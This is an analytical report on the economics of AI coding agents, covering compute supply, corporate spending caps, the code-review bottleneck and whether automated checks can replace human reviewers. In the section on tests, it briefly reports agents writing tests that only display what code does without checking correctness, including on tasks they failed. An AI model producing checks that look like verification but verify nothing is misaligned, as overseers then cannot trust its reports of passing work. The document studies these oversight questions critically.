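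Open weights don't remove the hardware cost. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would fill 1,400 gigabytes, more than the group of chips in the earlier example could hold. Most firms would still rent the model from a host, which in a shortage would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same memory. An open-weight rival therefore protects a firm from a laboratory's high margin but does little to protect it from a chip shortage, and it helps only with work that doesn't need the newest model.

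### How many agents could existing compute run?

People could keep their jobs simply because there aren't enough chips to run the AI agents that would replace them. Nobody publishes a count of agents, but it can be estimated roughly. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumed that Anthropic would average 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, keep it 60% busy and sell half of it to customers at an average of $1.75 per million tokens. That would bring in $45 billion a year, fairly close to Anthropic's actual revenue, from about 26 quadrillion tokens.

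If every customer used that capacity for the 200-step coding run, and each run took an hour, $45 billion would buy 3 billion runs a year at $15 each. That is about 340,000 agents running around the clock. Dividing total tokens by tokens per run instead gives about 145,000 agents. The estimates differ because most of the coding agent's tokens are cheap rereading, while 22V's average price implies a more expensive mix. Both estimates are for one gigawatt, the half of the capacity sold to customers.

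To compare this with human labour, suppose each run attempts two hours of an engineer's work, half the runs fail, and a full-time engineer works 2,000 hours a year. The last two rows below also assume 20 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, a round number for illustration.

| | Counting tokens | Counting dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once, per gigawatt | 145,000 | 340,000 |
| Equivalent engineers, per gigawatt | 0.6 million | 1.5 million |
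| Equivalent engineers, all 20 gigawatts | 13 million | 30 million |
| Equivalent engineers, a third of 20 gigawatts | 4 million | 10 million |

If the world has around 30 million professional programmers, also a rough figure, existing chips could do work equal to a large share of theirs. They probably couldn't do all of it, because chips are also needed for laboratory research and many other uses. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. A run that replaced six hours of work instead of two would triple the number of equivalent engineers, and an agent with caching switched off would use far more compute for the same work.

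The number of agents running at once is even less certain, because some spend most of their time waiting. In an Anthropic biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 10,500 tokens an hour each. The coding agent writes 200,000 tokens an hour, not counting what it reads. Chips that can support 340,000 busy coding agents might support several million agents like those in the biology project, but the larger group wouldn't necessarily get more done.

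Supply is also growing. In a later scenario, 22V assumes Anthropic has 7 gigawatts and better chips, and the price falls to $1.00 per million tokens. At that price, revenue of $200 billion would correspond to 200 quadrillion tokens a year, nearly eight times as many as before, with three and a half times the power. SemiAnalysis puts the recent market price of capacity at about $100 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would buy about 9 gigawatts at that rate, but SemiAnalysis thinks it has secured more.

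Replacing all office work would take far more compute. Lorica notes that Anthropic values the annual output of the world's knowledge workers at over $40 trillion. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is 2 trillion hours of work, which would need more than 600 gigawatts on the more generous of the two estimates. No company could build that within a few years. But if the compute needed for a given task fell tenfold a year, as some of the higher estimates of how fast prices are falling might suggest, the requirement would drop below 10 gigawatts after two years. The case for a lasting limit therefore depends on efficiency improving slowly.

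Even a serious chip shortage might not protect programmers' jobs for long, because their employers can outbid most other users. The coding run costs $7.50 per hour of human work it replaces, and the firm in the earlier break-even example could pay up to $36. Prices could rise almost fivefold before the firm went back to having people write the code, and by then many less valuable uses of the same chips would no longer be worth paying for.

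## Do high AI bills keep people in the loop?

A firm could pay several times what agents cost in 2026 before it would save money by having people write the code again. Companies nevertheless began to limit their engineers' AI spending that year. Most of these limits control how much work people hand to agents, not who checks the result, so they probably slow the spread of agents more than they extend the time people stay in the loop.

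### From rankings to caps

In early 2026 some large companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". An employee at Meta built a dashboard ranking the 250 heaviest users, which showed staff using over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some people ran agents for hours just to raise their rank. The dashboard closed after The Information reported the spending, according to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), for which SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 firms.

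Amazon scrapped a similar ranking because employees were gaming it with throwaway tasks, as Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) describes. The Financial Times had reported that the ranking was ended, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* (张).

Uber's overrun got the most attention. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, cites a report in The Information that engineers using Claude Code had exhausted the company's 2026 AI budget by April. According to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*, about 95% of Uber's engineers used such tools, but agents wrote only around 10% of its code.

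Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) first reported the cap on 2 June. Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month per agentic coding tool, so someone who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000. Staff can ask for more, and Uber decides case by case. Later accounts often describe the cap as $1,500 per employee, omitting that it applies to each tool separately.

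Willison (2026) didn't find Uber's budget overrun surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. The overrun is therefore better evidence of a bad forecast than of waste, although an Uber executive called the spending "harder to justify".

Other companies followed. In June, The Information reported that AT&T was limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta was curbing spending on Anthropic's models and other AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Microsoft set limits for its engineers in August, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. According to a leaked memo, Accenture centrally funds $29 of Claude use per person per month, and project budgets pay for the rest. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit (Waterschoot,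 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

In October, Apple cut the daily AI allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) adds that Apple is considering $100 and that some teams get only $25. Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200, almost three times Uber's limit for one tool.

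Huang and colleagues found that at many firms, most staff don't come close to limits like these. But at an aerospace manufacturer with a $250 monthly cap, some heavy users spent it all in four days. Caps mainly affect the people who run the most agents, who are also the most likely to leave them unattended.

### Heavy users and typical firms

The figure of $7,500 per employee per month comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that the top 1% of firms by AI spending per employee spent $7,449 per employee a month, the top 10% spent $611, and the median firm spent $11.38. By October, these figures had risen to $10,200, $801 and $16.32 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

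These bills cover more than coding. Ramp counts chatbot subscriptions, coding agents, API tokens and rented graphics chips, according to TechInformed. A start-up that sells an AI product may therefore look like a very heavy user because it spends so much on serving its own customers. The top 1% is also a small group, and its figure varies a lot. It fell 9.7% in August, when many engineers were on holiday.

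In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report from a survey of executives that American firms planned to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, including hardware, training and IT support. More than half expected to spend $200 or less, which is similar to Ramp's October median, which works out to $196 a year.

Software developers have larger AI bills, but these are still modest. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which puts the average cost of Claude Code at $150–250 per developer per month. Only 10% of users spend over $30 a day.

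### What a firm can do about the bill

A firm can run fewer agents. Engineers then have to choose which tasks to spend tokens on, so a person stays involved at the start of the process. Fewer runs also mean fewer pull requests, so reviewers can read a larger share of them. One American airline makes this choice project by project, and its finance team, which doesn't read the code, sets aside part of the expected revenue for tokens.

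Switching to cheaper models doesn't require a person, because software can choose the model. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that AT&T cut the cost of coding and other advanced tasks by up to 56% this way, with a 2% drop in quality. Open-source models handle 40% of AT&T's queries, and the company wants to raise that to 60–70%. A travel company that Huang and colleagues interviewed simply switched its default model from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, though employees can still select Opus.

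A cheaper model can make human review worthwhile again if the model makes more mistakes. Blake doesn't explain how AT&T measured quality, but suppose the 2% means two more failures per hundred tasks. In the earlier $5,000 example, a firm whose agent succeeds 96% of the time does slightly better without review, and failures cost it an average of $200 per task. At 94%, review saves money again, but review, fixes and missed failures together cost an average of $247 per task.

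The firm would lose $47 per task to save $8.40 on a $15 run. Without review, switching makes sense only when an undetected failure costs less than $420, and such work is rarely worth reviewing anyway.

Splitting work into shorter tasks with a human checkpoint between them keeps a person involved, but the token savings rarely cover the cost of that person's time. An agent rereads more text at each step as a run gets longer, so splitting the 200-step run on Fable 5.1 in half would cut its reading from 20 million tokens to 10 million, if the second half could start from a short summary. With caching, that saves $2.50, which pays for 75 seconds of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Without caching, it saves $100, which pays for 50 minutes. A firm that caches properly therefore needs another reason to add the checkpoint, such as catching a mistake before the agent builds on it.

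Finally, a firm can pay for agents by employing fewer people. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026) describes replacing several $60,000 marketing jobs with one much better-paid person. A software team that did the same would still have a human in the loop, but that person would have far more agent work to supervise, so this response is the most likely of the four to make approval a formality.

### Do agents cost more than engineers?

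Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at Nvidia, told Axios in April that compute for his team costs far more than its employees. Deep learning teams train and test models, so much of that compute would probably be necessary even if nobody used a coding agent. His comment is therefore weak evidence that agents cost more than the people they assist, though journalists used it that way in headlines.

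A fair comparison needs the full cost of employment, including benefits. The investor Tunguz estimates this cost at $224,000 a year for a senior software engineer in the United States. That is about $18,700 a month, or $112 an hour.

| AI spending | Per month | Share of $18,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm on Ramp, per employee | $16 | 0.1% |
| Average Claude Code developer | $150–250 | about 1% |
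| Top 10% of firms on Ramp, per employee | $801 | 4% |
| Uber's cap for one tool | $1,500 | 8% |
| Apple's reduced cap, 21 working days | $4,200 | 22% |
| Top 1% on Ramp, June report | $7,449 | 40% |
| Top 1% on Ramp, October | $10,200 | 55% |

The claim is therefore false for nearly all firms. Ramp said in June that very few firms, if any, spent as much on AI as on an engineer's salary. But its figures average over all employees, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending it can assign to a department. If that share held in the top 1%, October's figure would be about $22,000 per engineer if engineers were a third of the staff, or $14,700 if they were half. Some of the heaviest users may therefore have spent more on AI per engineer than on an engineer's salary, provided the money went on their own engineers' work and not on serving customers. The median researcher at OpenAI uses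 $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 a month, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices.

Even an AI bill larger than an engineer's salary wouldn't show that people are cheaper than AI, because the AI may add to her work rather than replace it. In that case the firm pays for both. A bill of $7,449 a month makes her 40% more expensive, so she has to produce about 40% more to justify it. Uber's $1,500 a month requires only 8% more, which seems easy to achieve.

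If agents replace an engineer's work, the firm should compare the bill with the hours replaced. The cached run on Fable 5.1 cost $7.50 for each hour the work would take a human. At that rate, $7,449 buys about 1,000 hours of attempted work. If half of that work succeeds, the firm gets 500 hours of finished work, or three months of an engineer's time, for less than half a month's employment cost.

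Someone still has to check which half of the runs succeeded. If review takes a fifth as long as the task, checking 1,000 hours of work takes 200 hours, more than the roughly 167 in a working month. One engineer could review roughly $6,250 worth of runs a month if she did nothing else. Uber's $1,500 cap for one tool would leave her with about 40 hours of review. On these assumptions, one person could review everything the agents produce under that cap, but not what they produce at the spending level of Ramp's top 1%.

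So far, firms that adopt AI heavily seem to be adding people. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) covers more than 21,000 American firms and reports that heavy adopters increased their headcount by about 10% over the following two years. But adopters were already growing faster, and "heavy" meant the top third of adopters, which started at around $30 per employee per month, so the study can't show what happens to jobs at a firm that spends $7,000. The executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues expected AI to reduce their demand for workers with degrees by 0.8% over 12 months.

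### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In the best-known prediction of this kind, the research firm Gartner (2026) said in June that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. Its analyst Nitish Tyagi expects firms to use more tokens as light users become regular ones, and expects vendors to raise prices to cover their investments. Vendors are also replacing flat fees with charges for usage. Gartner published no model or figures with the forecast, and didn't specify which developers' salaries it averaged.

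Spending per developer would have to grow about sixfold a year to rise from $200 a month to $18,700 a month by the end of 2028. Threefold growth a year would be enough to match the pay of a developer who earns $3,000 a month in a lower-wage location. Ramp's customers increased their total AI spending by only 1.65% in October, which is 22% a year if it continues.

Prices have also fallen, contrary to the forecast. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens dropped 21% in a month, and the sellers' high margins leave room for further cuts. A chip shortage could still push prices back up.

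The forecast is more plausible for the heaviest users. Spending per employee in Ramp's top 1% rose 37% between the June and November reports, and at that pace it would pass $18,700 during 2027. For the average developer, 2028 looks too early unless token use grows much faster than prices fall.

High spending wouldn't necessarily mean more human involvement. At $7.50 an hour, $18,700 a month would pay for about 2,500 hours of attempted work, three times as much as one engineer could review. If Gartner is right, the reason may be that firms have stopped reviewing most of the work they buy.

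### Does rationing lengthen the window?

Some evidence suggests that people still start most of the work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If agents ran around the clock, that share would be near 14%. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use. The data are better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an engineer who launches agents on weekdays and merges their code without reading it would produce the same weekly pattern. The data also can't show whether spending caps contributed to the fall.

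Expensive tokens don't make any one change more worth checking, but spending caps help preserve review while they last because they keep the queue of changes awaiting review short. However, a cap set in dollars loosens as tokens get cheaper. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price on Ramp fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by the end of the summer. At the lower price, an unchanged budget would buy 1.7 times as many tokens, although part of the decline came from firms choosing cheaper models.

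Some firms set no cap on AI spending. Databricks, which sells data software, doesn't limit its engineers' AI budgets, its head of engineering said in June. SemiAnalysis has no limit either, and a handful of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day. Cohen argues that a firm can recover from overspending by the next quarter but not from falling behind. This argument is easier to make when the bill is small, and some banks have no cap only because their staff have access to so few tools.

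Still, firms that don't cap AI spending will probably be the first to learn how little supervision agents need. If they manage safely with less, their competitors can raise their spending limits within days. Rationing is therefore likely to delay the spread of agents at cautious firms by months or perhaps a couple of years. It would extend the period in which humans stay in the loop only if prices stayed high for much longer than they have so far.

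## Can people keep up with reviewing what agents write?

Spending caps keep the review queue short at some firms, but elsewhere reviewers are falling behind. In the largest study so far, firms that adopted coding agents opened about 36% more pull requests, and these waited 60% longer for a reviewer. The firms moved people from coding to reviewing. Another company used software for most of the extra reviewing, and the share of changes it later reversed didn't rise.

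### More code, little more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data link code on GitHub to tasks in Jira, where firms list pieces of work as "issues". The online shop's double shipping charge might be one issue, resolved when engineers put the fix on the live site. This let Chen and Stratton check whether more code led to more finished work, which they couldn't have learned from counting pull requests.

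Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted later or not at all, before and after each adoption. If pull requests rise by 40% at the adopters and by 10% elsewhere over the same months, the estimated effect of agents is roughly 30 percentage points. This method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because a firm's adoption date depends partly on how long security and legal approval take, which has little to do with its growth.

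The August 2026 version covered 718 firms up to March. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of resolved issues didn't rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that engineers weren't taking on bigger issues.

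The November version extends the data to August 2026. It covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). The software writer Woodruff gives its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
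| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the range implied by the August results. Firms may be starting to turn more of the code into finished work because agents have improved or because firms have more experience with them, but the set of firms also changed between versions, which could explain some of the difference. Finished work still grew by less than a third as much as lines of code.

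### Too few reviewers or poor drafts?

Firms may have too few reviewers for so many pull requests, or agents may write worse drafts that take more effort to review. The difference affects how long humans will stay in the loop, because better models would write better drafts but wouldn't give a firm more people who understand its code.

Longer waits are consistent with both explanations. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random and takes a random time, the average wait in days is

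wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of pull requests that arrive each day and μ is the number the team can review. If seven arrive and the team can review ten, the average wait is about two hours of an eight-hour day. If nine arrive, it is about seven hours. But the wait is also about seven hours if seven still arrive and poor drafts slow the team down to eight a day. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how the two problems can combine, with defects that reviewers miss coming back later as bug-fix requests.

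The number of comments is more informative. It grew by about 88%, because pull requests and comments per pull request rose by about the same percentage. An increase in pull requests alone would give reviewers no obvious reason to say more about each one. Size explains little of the extra commenting, since the growth in lines and pull requests implies that the average pull request became only about 6% longer.

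Chen and Stratton's August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled.

Poor drafts therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, but stricter reviewing would produce similar data. One of the 21 engineers and managers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The company now requires a senior engineer to approve all such code, which could lengthen reviews even if the drafts were no worse than before. Reviewers may also ask more questions when the person who submitted the code didn't write it and can't explain it.

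Reviewers are also in short supply, and hiring won't fix that quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. Someone checking the shop's shipping fix has to know how discounts, taxes and refunds interact, which could take a new engineer months to learn. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and increased review labour by 43.4%. If total labour stayed the same, review rose from about a third of it to about half. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

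All these estimates are observational. A firm that buys agents may reorganise its teams or start a large project in the same months, and the estimates would then include the effects of those changes. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be better run than most, as Woodruff points out. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, which is reassuring, but the study has no data on outages.

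### The company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

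It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Much of the rise came in early 2026, among AI users and non-users alike, so AI could account for anything from about a 1.5-fold increase to the full 2.09-fold increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

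Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People commented on a smaller share of pull requests, but the total grew so much that the number they commented on still rose by roughly two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of close reading each reviewer could do seems to have been fairly fixed.

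The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, reversals would probably have risen when people reviewed less. But the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead, or the company may have skipped human review mainly for safe changes.

Some faults may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, because reversals don't capture incidents or code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

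The company was also an unusually good place to use agents. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with thirty-year-old payment software is unlikely to double its output in ten months.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For people who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions of the software) by 30%.

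Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly misleading. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* points out that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because such agents can't release software directly. The 30% comes from autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and from agents that work alongside a developer, which raised them by 20%. Together, those two kinds of tool raised commits by 140%, so it is fairer to compare the 30% with that figure.

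Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human work at the later stages. If both inputs start at 1 and, for illustration, have equal weight, then

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

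Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. With human effort fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Adding more code beyond that barely increases output. The exact ceiling depends on the weights, but there is always one when human effort is fixed and the elasticity is below 1.

The model fits the data, but that doesn't prove that reviewers are the constraint. Developers must also test and polish a product and find people who want it, and faster code review wouldn't increase demand. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

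Much of the disagreement between the three studies comes from what they count.

| | Chen and Stratton, November version | He and colleagues | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 655 firms | One firm with unlimited AI budgets | GitHub developers, mostly on public projects |
| Pull requests | +36% | +46% to +109% | +150% |
| Finished work | +14% (resolved issues) | No measure | +30% (releases) |

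He et al. had no issue-tracker data, so the company they studied could have doubled its pull requests while completing only slightly more of the work its customers wanted. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopts agents, including people who hardly use them, which lowers their estimates. Releases are a coarse measure because a project can put twice as many improvements into each version without publishing more often.

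The firms also handled the queue differently. Those in Chen and Stratton's study mostly kept people reviewing, and approvals slowed. The company that doubled its pull requests let many of them skip human review. Its merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra code was merged.

None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. The single-company data end in April, and Demirer and colleagues published in May, so both studies mostly describe autocomplete tools or closely supervised agents. Some widely repeated figures are older. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites Google's 2025 DORA study, which linked AI use to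 faster but less stable delivery. The newer studies don't find a clear fall in quality, possibly because the models have improved.

### How well do people review?

None of the three main studies measures what share of defects reviewers catch. Research from before coding agents suggests that finding bugs is a smaller part of review than people assume. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about keeping the code maintainable. The researchers didn't know how many bugs the code contained, so these figures don't show what share of them reviewers caught.

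How well reviewers catch defects depends a lot on how fast they read and how large the change is. The best-known figures come from a 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review tools. Reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, and SmartBear advised reviewing at most 400 lines at a time. At 400 lines an hour, the median pull request at He and colleagues' company, which is 61 lines, takes about nine minutes to review. A 2,000-line change that an agent wrote overnight takes five hours, and few reviewers will spend that long on it.

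Pull requests of that size may be getting more common. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, lines of code rose about 17-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold, so the average pull request became about seven times longer. Some of that added length may be material nobody needs to read closely, such as automatically generated files. But if agents keep taking on longer tasks, firms will have to either split the results into readable pieces or accept that reviewers will only skim them.

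Evidence on whether people trust agents' code too much is mixed. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The study appeared in January, before agents could work for many hours.

Heavy users of agents account for much of the shortfall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI projects, where a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about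 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

People don't seem especially trusting of agents' code when they read it. At the company that doubled its output, pull requests labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The bigger problem at that company was that people read a smaller share of all pull requests.

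A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that few firms have decided what checks agents' code needs before it goes live. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports answers from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. About 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code.

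CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an obvious interest in the finding that 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though Chen and Stratton's independent data are consistent with it. An agent can check its own work before a person sees it, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of organisations have dropped human review.

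### The value of removing the bottleneck

People who expect humans to stay in the loop can point out that firms are spending more of their engineers' time on review, even though most have bought AI reviewers. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, developers submitted more code and it needed more correction, but reported bugs didn't rise, probably because reviewers caught many of the problems. Woodruff had argued that most teams approve the extra code without reading it, but withdrew the claim days later, after reading the study.

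The same queue gives firms a strong reason to stop having people review code. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the years to 2031, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. A firm that expected even half of that gain would find it hard to justify making finished code wait for a busy engineer. When reviewers are scarce, skipping a review also becomes worthwhile at a lower success rate.

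Removing the bottleneck safely would take smaller changes, better tests, or tools that help reviewers understand a change faster. A firm could also speed up approvals less safely, by approving more changes automatically or setting its staff a target for time to merge. Woodruff worries that managers won't be able to tell the safe methods from the less safe ones, because both make approvals faster and the difference may take months to appear.

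The second route can quickly become normal. Within months of the technology chief's announcement, the company that doubled its pull requests had more of its code reviewed by software than by people. The change was a success by the company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, but that measure would not show whether the software missed problems that human reviewers had been catching.

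## Can automated checks replace the human reviewer?

Whether other firms can safely leave most reviewing to software, as the company that doubled its pull requests did, depends on what automated checks catch. These checks already seem good enough for many routine changes, and machine-checked proof has become far cheaper. But in the most thorough experiment so far, language models judging other agents' finished code did barely better than chance. Even a perfect check depends on someone having correctly stated what the software should do.

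### The argument for ending code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the most direct case for dropping the human reviewer. Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can now do all of this more cheaply than people. Monperrus considers having people review agents' code a dead end, because people approve whatever looks right and the review queue grows as coding speeds up. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus thinks that reviewing routine changes is already not worth the time.

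The evidence on defects doesn't fully support Monperrus's conclusion. Monperrus ran no new study and relies mainly on findings that agents solve most of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and that models write review comments similar in quality to those of trained people. But fixing a bug that somebody has already described is easier than finding a new one, and a well-written comment doesn't show that the reviewer would have caught a serious fault. The case against human reviewers also rests partly on the 2015 Microsoft study, which couldn't show what share of defects people caught.

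Automated checks meet some of the other goals better than others. Software already enforced much of coding style before agents existed, and agents can also check things like naming. An agent can explain any change on request, but a team learns from the explanation only if people read it. Monperrus accepts that informal conversation between engineers would suffer.

The claim that mandatory review is unstable has better support, since the company that doubled its pull requests soon let many of them skip human review. Monperrus's explanation, that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, has weaker support. Monperrus supports it with the same 2015 paper, which appeared long before agents wrote code. People at the company also commented slightly more on pull requests labelled as AI-written.

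Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how many faults people would catch that the agents missed. Monperrus argues that this number shrinks as agents improve, but doesn't estimate it. In the earlier $5,000 example, a $120 review pays for itself if it stops a fault in more than one change in forty.

Monperrus would still keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. That last exception could cover a lot of ordinary work. For example, if the online shop has promised some customers free delivery and nobody wrote it down where the agent could find it, even a small fix to the shipping charge would need a human reviewer.

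### Tests, static analysis and staged release

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the shipping fix, a test might place an order with a discount code and check that the total includes one shipping charge. This test will catch the same fault if it returns, but it can't show what happens with orders nobody thought of, such as one with two discount codes.

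Agents write plenty of tests, but many are weak. *Beyond Code Generation* describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of those tests only displayed what the code did, without checking that the result was correct. Filtering out weak tests helps. When Meta generated tests for Instagram, 75% built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had reached. Engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations that survived Meta's filters.

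Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. OpenAI audited 138 benchmark tasks that a leading model couldn't solve consistently and found serious problems in the tests or task description for 59.4% of them.

Passing the tests was also a poor guide to whether a project would accept the code, at least with earlier models. In research published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who had written the code. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

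The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the models could revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The result therefore describes earlier AI systems. The study also shows that human review is noisy, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can, for example, trace whether text typed by a customer can reach a database command unfiltered, including along paths that no test runs. GitHub checks agents' changes this way and also scans for leaked passwords and outside components with known flaws. GitHub reports that these checks have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities.

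Code that adds a shipping charge twice is still valid, so a static analyser would not normally flag it. This is a logic bug, meaning that the program runs normally but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

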